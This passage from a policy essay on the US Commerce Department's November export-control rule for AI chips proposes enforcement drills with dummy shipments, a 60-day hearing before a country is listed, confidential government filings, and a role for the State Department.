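A drill would be a fairer test. With a minister's permission, BIS could send a crate of dummy servers through the port of Santos with a false end user on the paperwork and see whether customs officers stop it. Brazil could pass or fail one drill by luck, but ten spread over a year would give it a record without waiting for a crime. A country that didn't enforce its law would also find the drills difficult to pass.

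### A hearing before or after the listing

The countries on the November list can make their case only after being listed, through the public comments. Because the rule is interim, BIS could still drop a country or add its reasons for the listings in the final version.

Under a better procedure, BIS would give a government the draft score and the unclassified evidence 60 days before making a decision. Smugglers might use that time to stock up. At the April 2025 rate, buyers in Malaysia could import more than 160,000 chips in 60 days. BIS could reduce this risk by placing the country in the watch tier on the day it sends the notice. Exporters would then have to report large sales 30 days ahead, and BIS could stop suspicious ones during the hearing.

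Governments may not want to publish everything they know about their own companies. BIS's comment procedure already lets businesses file a confidential version if they explain why it should stay secret and supply a public version. Governments could do the same, and BIS could similarly be required to provide an unclassified summary of each piece of secret evidence that raises a score.

The November rule allows the Commerce Secretary to bypass the State Department, but the department should take part in every hearing because its diplomats may have to ask the same government for help with the next shipment.
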